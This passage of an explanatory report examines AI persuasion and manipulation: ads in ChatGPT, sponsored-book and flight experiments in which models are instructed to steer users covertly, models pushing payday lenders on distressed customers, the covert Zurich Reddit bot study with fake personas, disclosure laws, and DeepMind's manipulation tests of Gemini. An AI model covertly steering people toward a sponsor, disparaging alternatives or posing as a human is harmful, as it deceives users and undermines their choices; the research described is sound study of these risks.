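The second probability is the difficult one, because the shopper never sees the answer she would have received without a sponsor. She hardly needs that answer to discount a labelled advert. But to detect slanted wording, someone would have to ask the assistant the same question many times, with and without the sponsor's instructions. To detect a change in what people want, they would have to follow those people for months. Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence that companies are shaping preferences in this way, but they cite an experiment in which factually accurate AI-written articles shifted readers' views on policy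 through selective emphasis.

### Adverts in ChatGPT and Google's AI answers

In February 2026 OpenAI began showing adverts to adults in the United States who use ChatGPT's free plan or its cheaper paid plan, Go. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the adverts are labelled, kept separate from the answer and do not influence it. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, but not anyone's chats. People can turn off personalisation, or avoid adverts altogether by paying for a more expensive plan or accepting fewer messages a day on the free plan.

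ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By the end of August its revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). It had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In late October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers and a total of 89 countries.

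Advertisers can't read the conversation, but OpenAI's software reads it on their behalf and matches adverts to the topic, to past chats and to the adverts a person has responded to before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the software turns the conversation into search queries and looks for adverts that might fit, while a language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates. An auction then decides between them. Qiu and Mei describe it as a second-price auction (the runner-up's bid sets what the winner pays) weighted by how relevant each advert is to the conversation. All of this runs separately from the system that writes the reply, so a fault in the advertising software cannot delay an answer.

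OpenAI has also restricted where adverts can appear. During the test it excluded accounts it believed belonged to under-18s, and conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October the company announced picture adverts that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, and described checks that help keep adverts out of "emotionally vulnerable" conversations. If those checks work, the widower in the previous section would not see an advert when writing about the silence in his house.

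Google places adverts above and below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some countries inside them. Qiu and Mei report that, as of May 2026, Google filled these spaces from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns and showed the adverts to all users by default. They describe Google's adverts, too, as labelled and visually separate from the generated text. An advert inside a summary is still easier to mistake for part of it than one underneath. Microsoft puts adverts below Copilot's answers, with a sentence explaining how each relates to the conversation. Anthropic says that Claude will carry no adverts or unrequested product placements.

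Qiu and Mei knew of no major assistant that publicly offered advertisers a place in the wording of its answers. Still, outsiders largely have to trust a company's promise to keep answers separate from adverts. Researchers could test OpenAI's promise by repeatedly putting the same few hundred shopping questions to accounts with and without adverts and comparing which brands the answers name. If answers on the accounts with adverts consistently favoured advertisers more, that would be strong evidence that the promise had failed. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it had held, because the company could have tilted the answers on both kinds of account.

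A company that promises not to let advertising alter its assistant's recommendations could still let it change the conversation. For example, the assistant could end more of its answers by offering to compare products, which would create more places for adverts. Perplexity, an AI search company, once sold sponsored follow-up questions, though it has reportedly phased them out.

### The few options people see

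Even an assistant with no sponsor has to decide which products to mention. Shops and search engines make similar decisions, but a shopper can walk along the shelf or scroll down to see more. An assistant typically names a handful of products, and the person may never think of the others.

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five categories, repeating every request 40 times per model, to see which brands were left out. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list of cordless drills, while Craftsman and Black+Decker appeared in none. The models never suggested a Braun or Philips coffee maker, or a hiking jacket from L.L.Bean. No company had paid for these results, but the models tended to favor expensive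 brands of drills and jackets, so someone looking for a cheap one could get poor advice even from an assistant that nobody had tried to bias.

Describing the customer's needs in more detail helped only partly. The researchers wrote requests from imaginary customers whom the missing brands should suit, such as a weekend hobbyist who wanted a drill for home projects. Craftsman then appeared in 35% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When the requests borrowed phrases from the brands' marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. The models evidently had information about both brands but seldom included them when answering ordinary questions. The researchers had switched off web search, so an assistant that looks products up might do better.

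Sellers can influence an assistant's recommendations without paying its operator, by changing the product descriptions that the model reads. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and ingredients, only one of which had a real brand name. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But this preference was weak. In head-to-head comparisons, an unknown brand needed a lead of less than a tenth of a star in customer ratings to win half the time.

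Improving a product's description worked as well as improving the product. With identical products, the unknown brand normally won about 4% of comparisons. When its description cited evidence that the researchers had made up, such as a clinical trial, it won 73%. Warnings that stock was running out raised the figure only to 12%. Familiar sales pressure therefore had little effect on the models' choices, while false evidence had a large one. This leaves shoppers less protected than it seems, because they could have recognised the sales pressure themselves.

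An assistant that books or buys things for people can narrow their options before they see any list. If it searches for a hotel through Expedia, for example, the person never sees rooms available only on Booking.com. Qiu and Mei regard this as a stronger form of exclusion than a low search ranking, since a person can scroll down to a low result.

### A book for 2,012 readers

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) provide the most direct test of sponsored advice in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone who paid no attention to sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

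The researchers randomly assigned people to five conditions. One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. In the first chat condition, the sponsored book appeared first but had a neutral description. In the second, the model was also instructed to persuade people to take it. The third added a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and labeled each one "Sponsored". In the fourth, the model was instructed to persuade people without letting them notice.

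| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

A person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

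Neither changing the order of the books nor replacing the search page with a chatbot had much effect. The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the figure 34 percentage points above that for neutral chat, and the five models were about equally persuasive. In this experiment, the third level of influence was far stronger than the second. Order might matter more in a longer list, since the chatbot retrieved only five books at a time.

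The models' descriptions of the books help explain the result. Descriptions of sponsored books were about 67 words longer and had far more superlatives, while descriptions of the other books included warnings or lukewarm remarks much more often. Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the models made more of these discouraging remarks or described the unsponsored books more flatly. Superlatives had no such link to users' choices, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book received them. The models' tactics emerged during each conversation instead of being assigned in advance, so the pattern doesn't prove that criticizing the alternatives caused the choices. But it suggests that a user who watches only for exaggerated praise could miss much of what is influencing her.

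When the models concealed that they were promoting the sponsored books, their replies contained less in favour of those books and persuaded fewer people, though still far more than the neutral chatbot did. Only slightly more people noticed a bias than on the search page, and the difference could be due to chance. A company worried about complaints might accept weaker persuasion if fewer customers noticed the bias.

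Salvi and colleagues predicted that the labels would reduce the number of sponsored choices. The fall of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence that labels do nothing than it may seem. The margin of error runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, and the labelled condition belonged to a second study two weeks after the first. More than half of the people in the labelled condition still chose a sponsored book, and six in ten reported no bias, even after reading a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books. The researchers suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it to how enthusiastically the chatbot promoted it. The models also sometimes undermined the labels by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

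This result doesn't directly apply to ChatGPT's adverts. In the experiment, the chatbot itself recommended the labelled book, whereas OpenAI says that its labelled adverts have no connection with the answer above them. An advert that people can tell apart from the advice may well be easier to discount.

Readers also had little to lose by following the chatbot's advice, because nobody spent their own money and all five books in a set matched the reader's request. People might resist more when buying a laptop or choosing a pension. On the other hand, the software picked the sponsored books at random, whereas a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them.

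### Who kept the book

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them which books had been sponsored and let them decide again.

| Condition | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation | Keepers who switched to cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 of 133 (8%) |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 of 122 (11%) |
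| Chat with persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 of 152 (17%) |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 of 155 (15%) |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 of 154 (16%) |

In the main persuasion condition of the study by Salvi and colleagues, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book switched to cash, or about one in six. Five others switched from cash to the book, so the number keeping a book fell by a net 14%. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the share of all participants keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. The fall is better measured against those who had kept a book, because people who had already taken the dollar had none to give up.

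The proportion may have been higher among people whose book was sponsored, but the published tables don't separate them. If 61% of the kept books were sponsored, the same share as among all chosen books, that would be about 93 people. If all 26 people who switched were in this group, 28% of it gave up the book. Some of them might have switched only because they were asked twice, as a few people did in the search condition.

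People persuaded by the chatbots kept their books at least as often as people who had used the search page. The researchers conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, but the evidence supports a more modest claim. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet more than 60% of people in every condition preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so most of the choices that the chatbots redirected were probably not strong preferences to begin with. The redirection still harms writers whose books weren't sponsored, because a publisher pays for a sale however little the buyer wanted the book.

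Keeping the book also doesn't show that people accepted the method. The test described earlier is whether people are content with how they reached a decision, but this experiment gave them a choice between the book and a dollar. Someone who felt used by the chatbot could still sensibly keep a book worth seven dollars. Cash was the only alternative, so people who wished they had picked a different book couldn't switch. In a better experiment, people could choose again from the whole catalogue, and researchers would separately ask them what they thought of the chatbot's conduct.

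### Asking for a table

If labels give people limited protection, people might protect themselves by asking better questions. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a scenario devised by Wu and co-authors, in which a model acts as the assistant on a travel site that has a deal with certain airlines. A simulated customer wants to fly to Mumbai and can choose between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. Maier's team ran the test on ten freely downloadable models and two of OpenAI's, then added a short request to the customer's message.

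| Customer's extra request | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

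The customer's request for a table reduced sponsored recommendations more than anything the researchers tried on the operator's side. For GPT-4o, it reduced them to zero, while an instruction in the system prompt to serve only the customer reduced them from 45% to 26%.

The title overstates the table's role, though. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. No condition used a request for a table alone. The customer's message already listed both flights and their prices, so the model could not leave out the cheaper one. A real shopper depends on the assistant to find the options, and a neat table can make an incomplete list look thorough.

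Price is also an easier standard to choose by for flights than for most purchases. Readers in the book experiment would have needed a different one, since asking for the cheapest acceptable novel is not useful. The OpenAI models tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old, and the test left out Claude and Gemini. Maier and colleagues nonetheless call the ability to write such requests the strongest remedy they measured, and they recommend that schools teach it.

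Maier and colleagues identify one case in which asking for a comparison would not help. When a system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, both OpenAI models did so in all 200 conversations with a customer in financial distress, and the open models did so in 96% of theirs. Someone who urgently needs money may not think to ask for a comparison, and a table of three payday lenders would list only bad options. Maier and colleagues conclude that the protection has to come from how developers train the model.

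For ordinary purchases, the shopper with the broken coffee maker can still improve her chances. She can state her budget and what matters to her before she sees any products, then ask what the assistant left out and what is wrong with its first choice. She could also ask another company's assistant the same question, since a sponsor is less likely to have paid both. Software that shops for her might be harder to sway with adverts, but it can be swayed in other ways. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which AI shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those that the selling platform endorsed.

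### When a voter asks whom to vote for

The undecided voter in the mayoral race might ignore the campaign's texts and ask a general assistant whom to vote for. No campaign has written that assistant's system prompt, so it has no client. It must still choose which of the four candidates to discuss, which issues to compare and which facts to put first. Those choices could influence the vote even if no one intended them to favour a candidate. Qiu and Mei cite research in which biased models moved people's opinions against their party loyalties.

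The rules of OpenAI's test kept adverts away from politics, so a campaign could not have bought one in that conversation. That exclusion may not be permanent. OpenAI's list of what "will always remain true" of its advertising includes independent answers, private conversations and control for users, but not the exclusion of politics.

A cheaper way for campaigns to influence assistants is to publish material that the assistants will repeat. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after the search engine optimisation that websites use to rise in Google's rankings. Research cited by Qiu and Mei found that adding quotations, statistics and references to a web page could make it up to about 40% more visible in AI answers. A mayoral campaign could replace the slogan "better buses for all" with a page that gives the new route, its cost and a link to the city budget. Assistants could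 then give voters these details, and people who visit the page would see them too.

The same technique can spread falsehoods. The models that accepted an invented clinical trial for a face cream might also accept an invented "independent study" of a transport plan. The voter would hear the claim from an assistant she regards as neutral, and the assistant's operator would have no sponsor to disclose because no one had paid it. A link to the source of each claim would help her more than an advertising label.

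It is harder to say whether the tactic would give any candidate a lasting advantage. In Chu and Hou's experiments, when one unknown skincare brand used evidence-style language, recommendations for the famous brand fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine unknown brands did so, recommendations for the famous brand recovered to 94%. If every campaign optimised its website in the same way, the gains might cancel out and leave the best-known candidate ahead again. But the skincare products differed only in their names and descriptions, while candidates disagree about things that voters care about.

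The amount of other material available probably matters more. For a presidential candidate, an assistant can draw on thousands of news reports besides the candidate's website. In a race for a school board or a local court, the candidates' own pages may be most of the available material, and one candidate may have published far more than the others.

A voter would need to change the request that worked for flights, because an election has no equivalent of the cheapest acceptable ticket. She could choose the issues herself and ask for a table of each candidate's position, with links to the candidates' own statements and to independent reporting. She could then ask for the best case for each candidate and decide without asking the assistant to pick one. She can easily check whether the table leaves out a candidate by comparing it with the official ballot.

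## Telling people that they are talking to an AI and who pays for it

A shopper who asks an assistant what it left out, or a voter who checks its table against the ballot, already suspects that the answer may be one-sided. Most people have no particular reason to suspect this. Disclosure is the easiest way to give them a reason, and lawmakers have mostly started by requiring companies to say that the speaker is an AI. People might want to know several other things, some of which would probably help them more.

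### Four things to disclose

In the invented race for mayor, the campaign's AI could tell the undecided voter that it is a machine, that the campaign pays for it, that it is trying to win her vote, and that it has saved her remark about her mother's fall. Each fact would help her in a different way.

A person who knows she is talking to a machine can discount any claim that depends on the speaker being human, such as "I take that bus myself", which can't be true. She also need not worry about hurting anyone's feelings by ending the conversation. But she has no new reason to doubt the figures it gives for the bus route.

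She can use the client's name to work out which omissions to look for. If the campaign is paying, she can expect to hear about the bus line but not about what the city would cut to afford it. This works only if she recognises the name. She couldn't tell from the name "Defend Our Courts", the committee behind the Wisconsin texts, which side it is on.

People can usually tell a campaign's aim from its name, but an AI assistant or companion can have a sponsor and still seem to be giving neutral advice. Someone who knows that the AI is trying to change her mind can treat what it says as one side's case and look for the other side's before deciding.

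If she knows what data the campaign holds, she can ask whether the dark bus stop came up because it matters to the city or because it frightens her. This fact is probably the hardest to use, since she would have to notice how a message is affecting her feelings while she is having them. In the microtargeting experiment described earlier, a warning did not remove the advantage of adverts matched to people's personalities.

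All four facts protect her autonomy only if she remembers them at the right moment and they change how she weighs what she hears. If she reads and believes a notice but then forgets it, the notice only corrects a false belief about the speaker.

### An AI label that readers believed

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling people that an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. GPT-4o wrote a message in favour of each of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Each of the 1,601 American participants rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message and rated it again. The researchers randomly told each participant that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert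 had written it, or nothing about the author.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made no measurable difference to this increase, although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it. Compared with no label, it changed the effect by 0.11 points, with a margin of error from 1.73 points less persuasion to 1.96 points more. The label could still reduce the message's influence slightly, but probably by less than a fifth. It also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

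Older participants were a partial exception, as they responded less well to the AI label than to the human expert label. But the more relevant comparison for a labelling law is between an AI label and no label, because the law would add a label where there is now none. That difference was close to zero.

Several features of the experiment made a strong effect unlikely. The label "expert AI model" is flattering, and the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which don't depend much on who wrote the text. Many readers also wouldn't have mistaken the author for a human without the label. Among those who saw no label, 31% thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure.

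Other experiments have found that people rate messages lower when told an AI wrote them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human, and another in which they disliked vaccine messages labelled as AI-written. These studies asked people what they thought of a message, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether it changed their opinions. The two measures can give different results. In a third study from the survey, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

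The AI label could even help the client. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, an article from Stanford's business school, suggests that people who would tune out an argument from a human may find it more credible from an AI. This may be because a machine seems to have no stake in the matter. People would then need the client's name to correct the impression the label had created.

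### Warning people which way the AI leans

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, gave people a reason to doubt an AI's neutrality. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence. Everyone knew they were talking to ChatGPT, so the experiment varied only what else they knew about it.

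| What participants read beforehand | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| AI systems in general may be biased | About the same | None measurable |
| ChatGPT's training data may tilt it against your party's views | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | 0.86 | 28% |

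The general caution to treat AI systems as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth", similar to the small print under many commercial chatbots, had no detectable effect. The strongest warning mentioned Sam Altman's real donations and statements, and showed him beside either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was more likely to distrust. It cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. The difference between the two party warnings could easily be due to chance.

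People who read the strongest version of the warning wrote more and argued back more than the control group did. They were testing the argument instead of ignoring it, which is roughly what a defender of autonomy would want.

Unlike an AI label, a stated bias helps people decide which claims to doubt, because it shows them which way any errors probably run. A warning may not need to suggest a motive to have this effect. The milder warning attributed the bias to training data and described such systems as designed to be neutral, so it didn't imply that anyone wanted to mislead. Naming a paying client would indicate both the direction of any bias and a motive for it, which is a reason to expect it to work better than an AI label.

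Another possible explanation is party loyalty. Participants may have argued back because the warning made ChatGPT look like a political opponent, and few people see a coffee machine manufacturer that way. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment also indicated a commercial interest, but the fall in sponsored choices was too small to rule out chance. To separate the two explanations, researchers could hold the same sales conversation with three groups, telling the first only that it is talking to an AI, the second also who pays for it, and the third all of this and what the payer wants.

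Such a study could also test the effect of disclosing the AI's aim, on which there is little evidence. In the exchange about college fees, the AI said at the start that it was designed to persuade, and conversations in that study still shifted many people's views. The announcement doesn't stop persuasion, but it might reduce it.

However, a warning can reduce persuasion without increasing autonomy. The participants who resisted ChatGPT were mostly resisting the correction of a mistaken belief. They also seem to have applied the warning indiscriminately, since DiGiuseppe and Robison report that it reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief fitted the participant's party. If a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, its argument against rent control should become more believable, because it goes against the supposed bias. The strongest warning also made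 people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

For the same reason, the AI label's failure to reduce persuasion looks less bad. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the errors in their messages, so readers lost nothing by ignoring the label. A good disclosure would make weak or false arguments less persuasive without weakening sound ones. An experiment would have to include both kinds of argument to test whether any disclosure does this.

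### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without making any of the four disclosures. The forum has almost four million users, who post opinions, invite others to argue against them, and award a "delta" to commenters who make them reconsider. The researchers describe their method in their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

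Software selected new posts that the models could answer without recent news and assigned each to one of three methods. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalised replies also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third method used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. The models drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the winning reply typically appeared after about 15 minutes, under an account that looked like an ordinary user's.

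| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human comments | 3% |

The personal profiles, perhaps the most intrusive part of the design, added almost nothing, which agrees with most of the experiments on demographic tailoring. The researchers report that users never said they suspected an AI had written the comments.

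The comparison with humans needs some caution because the AI posted the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes even hastily written replies. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but dropped more than half from the analysis because those posts had since been deleted. If people who kept their opinions were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rates would be too high. A delta can also mark a small concession. Even so, the study answers one of the main objections to the laboratory experiments, because the people in it had chosen to be there and nobody paid them to read the replies.

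Some of the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to a post by the forum's moderators described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). An AI label would have mattered a great deal here, because "I am a black man" gives a reader a reason to be persuaded only if it is true, whereas an argument from crime statistics is just as strong whoever makes it. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI authorship when messages sound more personal. The case for labels is therefore stronger for personal testimony than for the fact-heavy arguments in their experiment.

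The Reddit study can't show how much the secrecy contributed, because it had no group that received labelled replies. The researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and the forum's rules banned AI-written comments anyway.

### How the forum and the university responded

The moderators told their members about the experiment on 26 April 2025, after the researchers had informed them of it. The moderators wrote that members did not join the forum to debate with an AI "or to be experimented upon" (quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025). They complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University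 worried about the effect on the forum, since people who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop arguing in good faith.

At first the university argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, though it had formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands", and the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish, according to *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers later apologised and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

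The researchers wrote in their summary that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But according to the university, the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and given the team non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. 404 Media also found that the researchers had falsely told the profiling model that users had given informed consent, so it need not "worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns."

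The researchers reasonably argued that paid volunteers who know they are being watched may behave differently from people on a real forum, and that anyone planning a covert campaign would not ask permission. But they could have asked the moderators to recruit members willing to receive some unlabelled AI replies over the following months. These volunteers might have been more suspicious than other users, making the results less realistic, but they would have agreed to the deception in advance.

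The episode is also a rough version of the test in which people are told how an influence worked and asked whether they accept it. Many members objected to the method, regardless of what they thought of the arguments. The most informative reactions would come from members who had awarded a delta to a machine, but an angry comment thread is a poor way to find out what they thought.

### What European law requires

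Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of conversational AI to let people know that they are talking to a machine. The rule covers existing systems as well as new ones. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content their systems generate, but that extension did not cover the notice to people in a conversation. A provider is the company that offers the system under its own name, so the duty would usually bind a texting vendor and not the campaign that hires it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

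The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out the details. One prominent notice before the first exchange is normally enough. AI companions, AI financial advisers and systems that talk to people in distress will probably need to repeat it, and any system must disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions doesn't count. A vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough on its own, so the Wisconsin opener, "I'm a virtual assistant", might not have satisfied the Commission. Providers can skip the notice only if an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that they were talking to an AI.

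Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines go further and say that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as handling correspondence or making purchases, must also disclose the person they act for. However, the guidelines are not binding, and Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, notes that another part of their treatment of agents also goes beyond the Article's literal text. The EU's Court of Justice could therefore read the duty more narrowly.

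Even the broader reading may not cover sponsored advice. An assistant that helps a shopper find a coffee machine nominally acts on her behalf, even when the manufacturer pays for the recommendation, so it could truthfully name her as the person it works for. A notice that satisfies Article 50 need not mention the payment, though other laws may require the assistant to disclose it, just as separate EU rules require political advertisers to disclose who funds them.

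The general chatbot notice doesn't have to state a persuasive aim either, and the Commission leaves information about personal data to data protection law. Article 50 does require organisations to tell people when they use an emotion recognition system on them, but the Act defines these systems by their use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A bank that inferred Mara's anxiety from what she typed and when she opened her pension forecast would not have to give that notice.

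Two exclusions are relevant to the Reddit case. The Act does not cover systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, so Article 50 would probably not have required the Zurich team to identify its bots, although research ethics and data protection rules would still have applied. The notice is also unnecessary when the recipient is really talking to a human, who properly reviews and sends each AI-written message. The possibility that a human could step in is not enough. A campaign might still have one volunteer click "send" on hundreds of AI replies an hour, and regulators would have to decide whether that is a proper review.

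### American rules for campaign bots

California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, NPR reported in July 2026. A bill then pending in New Jersey would require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election information. As NPR describes them, none of these measures requires campaigns to say who is paying for the AI, what it is meant to achieve or what data it uses.

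The notice belongs in the first message, since most recipients never reach a second. But the strategist Eric Wilson says a human usually writes the opening text and the AI takes over after the voter replies, which makes it less clear which message counts as the first. If the opening text doesn't mention the AI, the AI's first reply has to, or the voter may think she is still texting the person who wrote to her.

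People who sell campaign texting disagree about how disclosing the use of AI affects it. Josh Justice, who prefers a disclaimer to none, told NPR that a disclaimer still "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing." Andrew Missey of Convos, which encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the opening text, told Campaigns & Elections that some people are reluctant to talk to an AI, while others are more likely to reply and have longer conversations when they know. He called this evidence anecdotal.

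Missey's claim is plausible. Some people may prefer to put a naive question to a machine, which won't judge them or run out of patience. They would at least know they were choosing to talk to an AI. But if the label brings more people into the conversation without making the arguments less persuasive, it could increase a client's total influence. Convos could measure the effect of fuller disclosure by telling every recipient that they are talking to an AI, and also telling a random half who is paying for it and that the aim is to win their vote.

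## How developers and campaign professionals test for and limit manipulation

Disclosure leaves people to defend themselves once a conversation has begun, but others can act sooner. Before releasing a model, developers can test whether it manipulates people, and they can turn away clients who want to use it for manipulation. Companies that sell campaign texting can decide what they are willing to build.

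### Petitions, funds and sleeping tablets

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 people, of whom 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India (Akbulut et al.). Each study covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country.

Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they said how much they supported a proposal, such as a reform of India's farm subsidies. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. In the health studies, they chose between two fictional supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

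They then randomly split the participants into three groups of about equal size. One group read information cards that favoured one side. The other two chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges, each under one of the two system prompts described earlier. Both the "explicit steering" and "non-explicit steering" prompts gave the model a covert goal, such as steering the person towards the risky fund, but only the explicit one told it to use manipulative techniques.

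After giving their opinion again, participants made two decisions that they believed were real. In one, they could sign a petition or ask to talk to a financial or health adviser, at no cost. In the other, they could take some of their bonus for taking part, which was a few dollars at most, and donate it to a campaign group, invest it in the strategy they had chosen or exchange it for a trial supply of the supplement. The researchers revealed the pretence at the end.

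In the table, people "switched sides" if they started opposed to the position the cards or the AI favoured and ended up beyond the midpoint of the scale. They "became surer" if they started neutral or in agreement and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| | Information cards | AI given only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
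| Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Became surer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Became surer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health** | | | |
| Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Became surer | 58% | 50% | 59% |
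| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Talking to the AI made the biggest difference in finance, and it changed opinions more than actions. It clearly increased petition signing and investment of the bonus. The small rise in donations could be due to chance, and decisions about health advice and supplements did not differ measurably between groups.

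These figures include every change of mind, whatever caused it. Someone who asked Gemini how the funds worked may have understood them better than someone who read six short cards. Only the difference between the last two columns shows the effect of manipulation, and in nine of the 12 rows that difference is small enough to be due to chance. The three exceptions are the finance row for how many people became surer and the two health rows that measure opinion.

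On health, fewer people became surer after talking to the AI that was given only a goal than after reading the cards. Participants found that version repetitive and not very knowledgeable, which Akbulut and colleagues think may reflect Gemini's built-in caution about medical topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users. Telling the AI to manipulate people raised the share who switched sides by 14 percentage points, the largest effect of that instruction in any of the three subjects.

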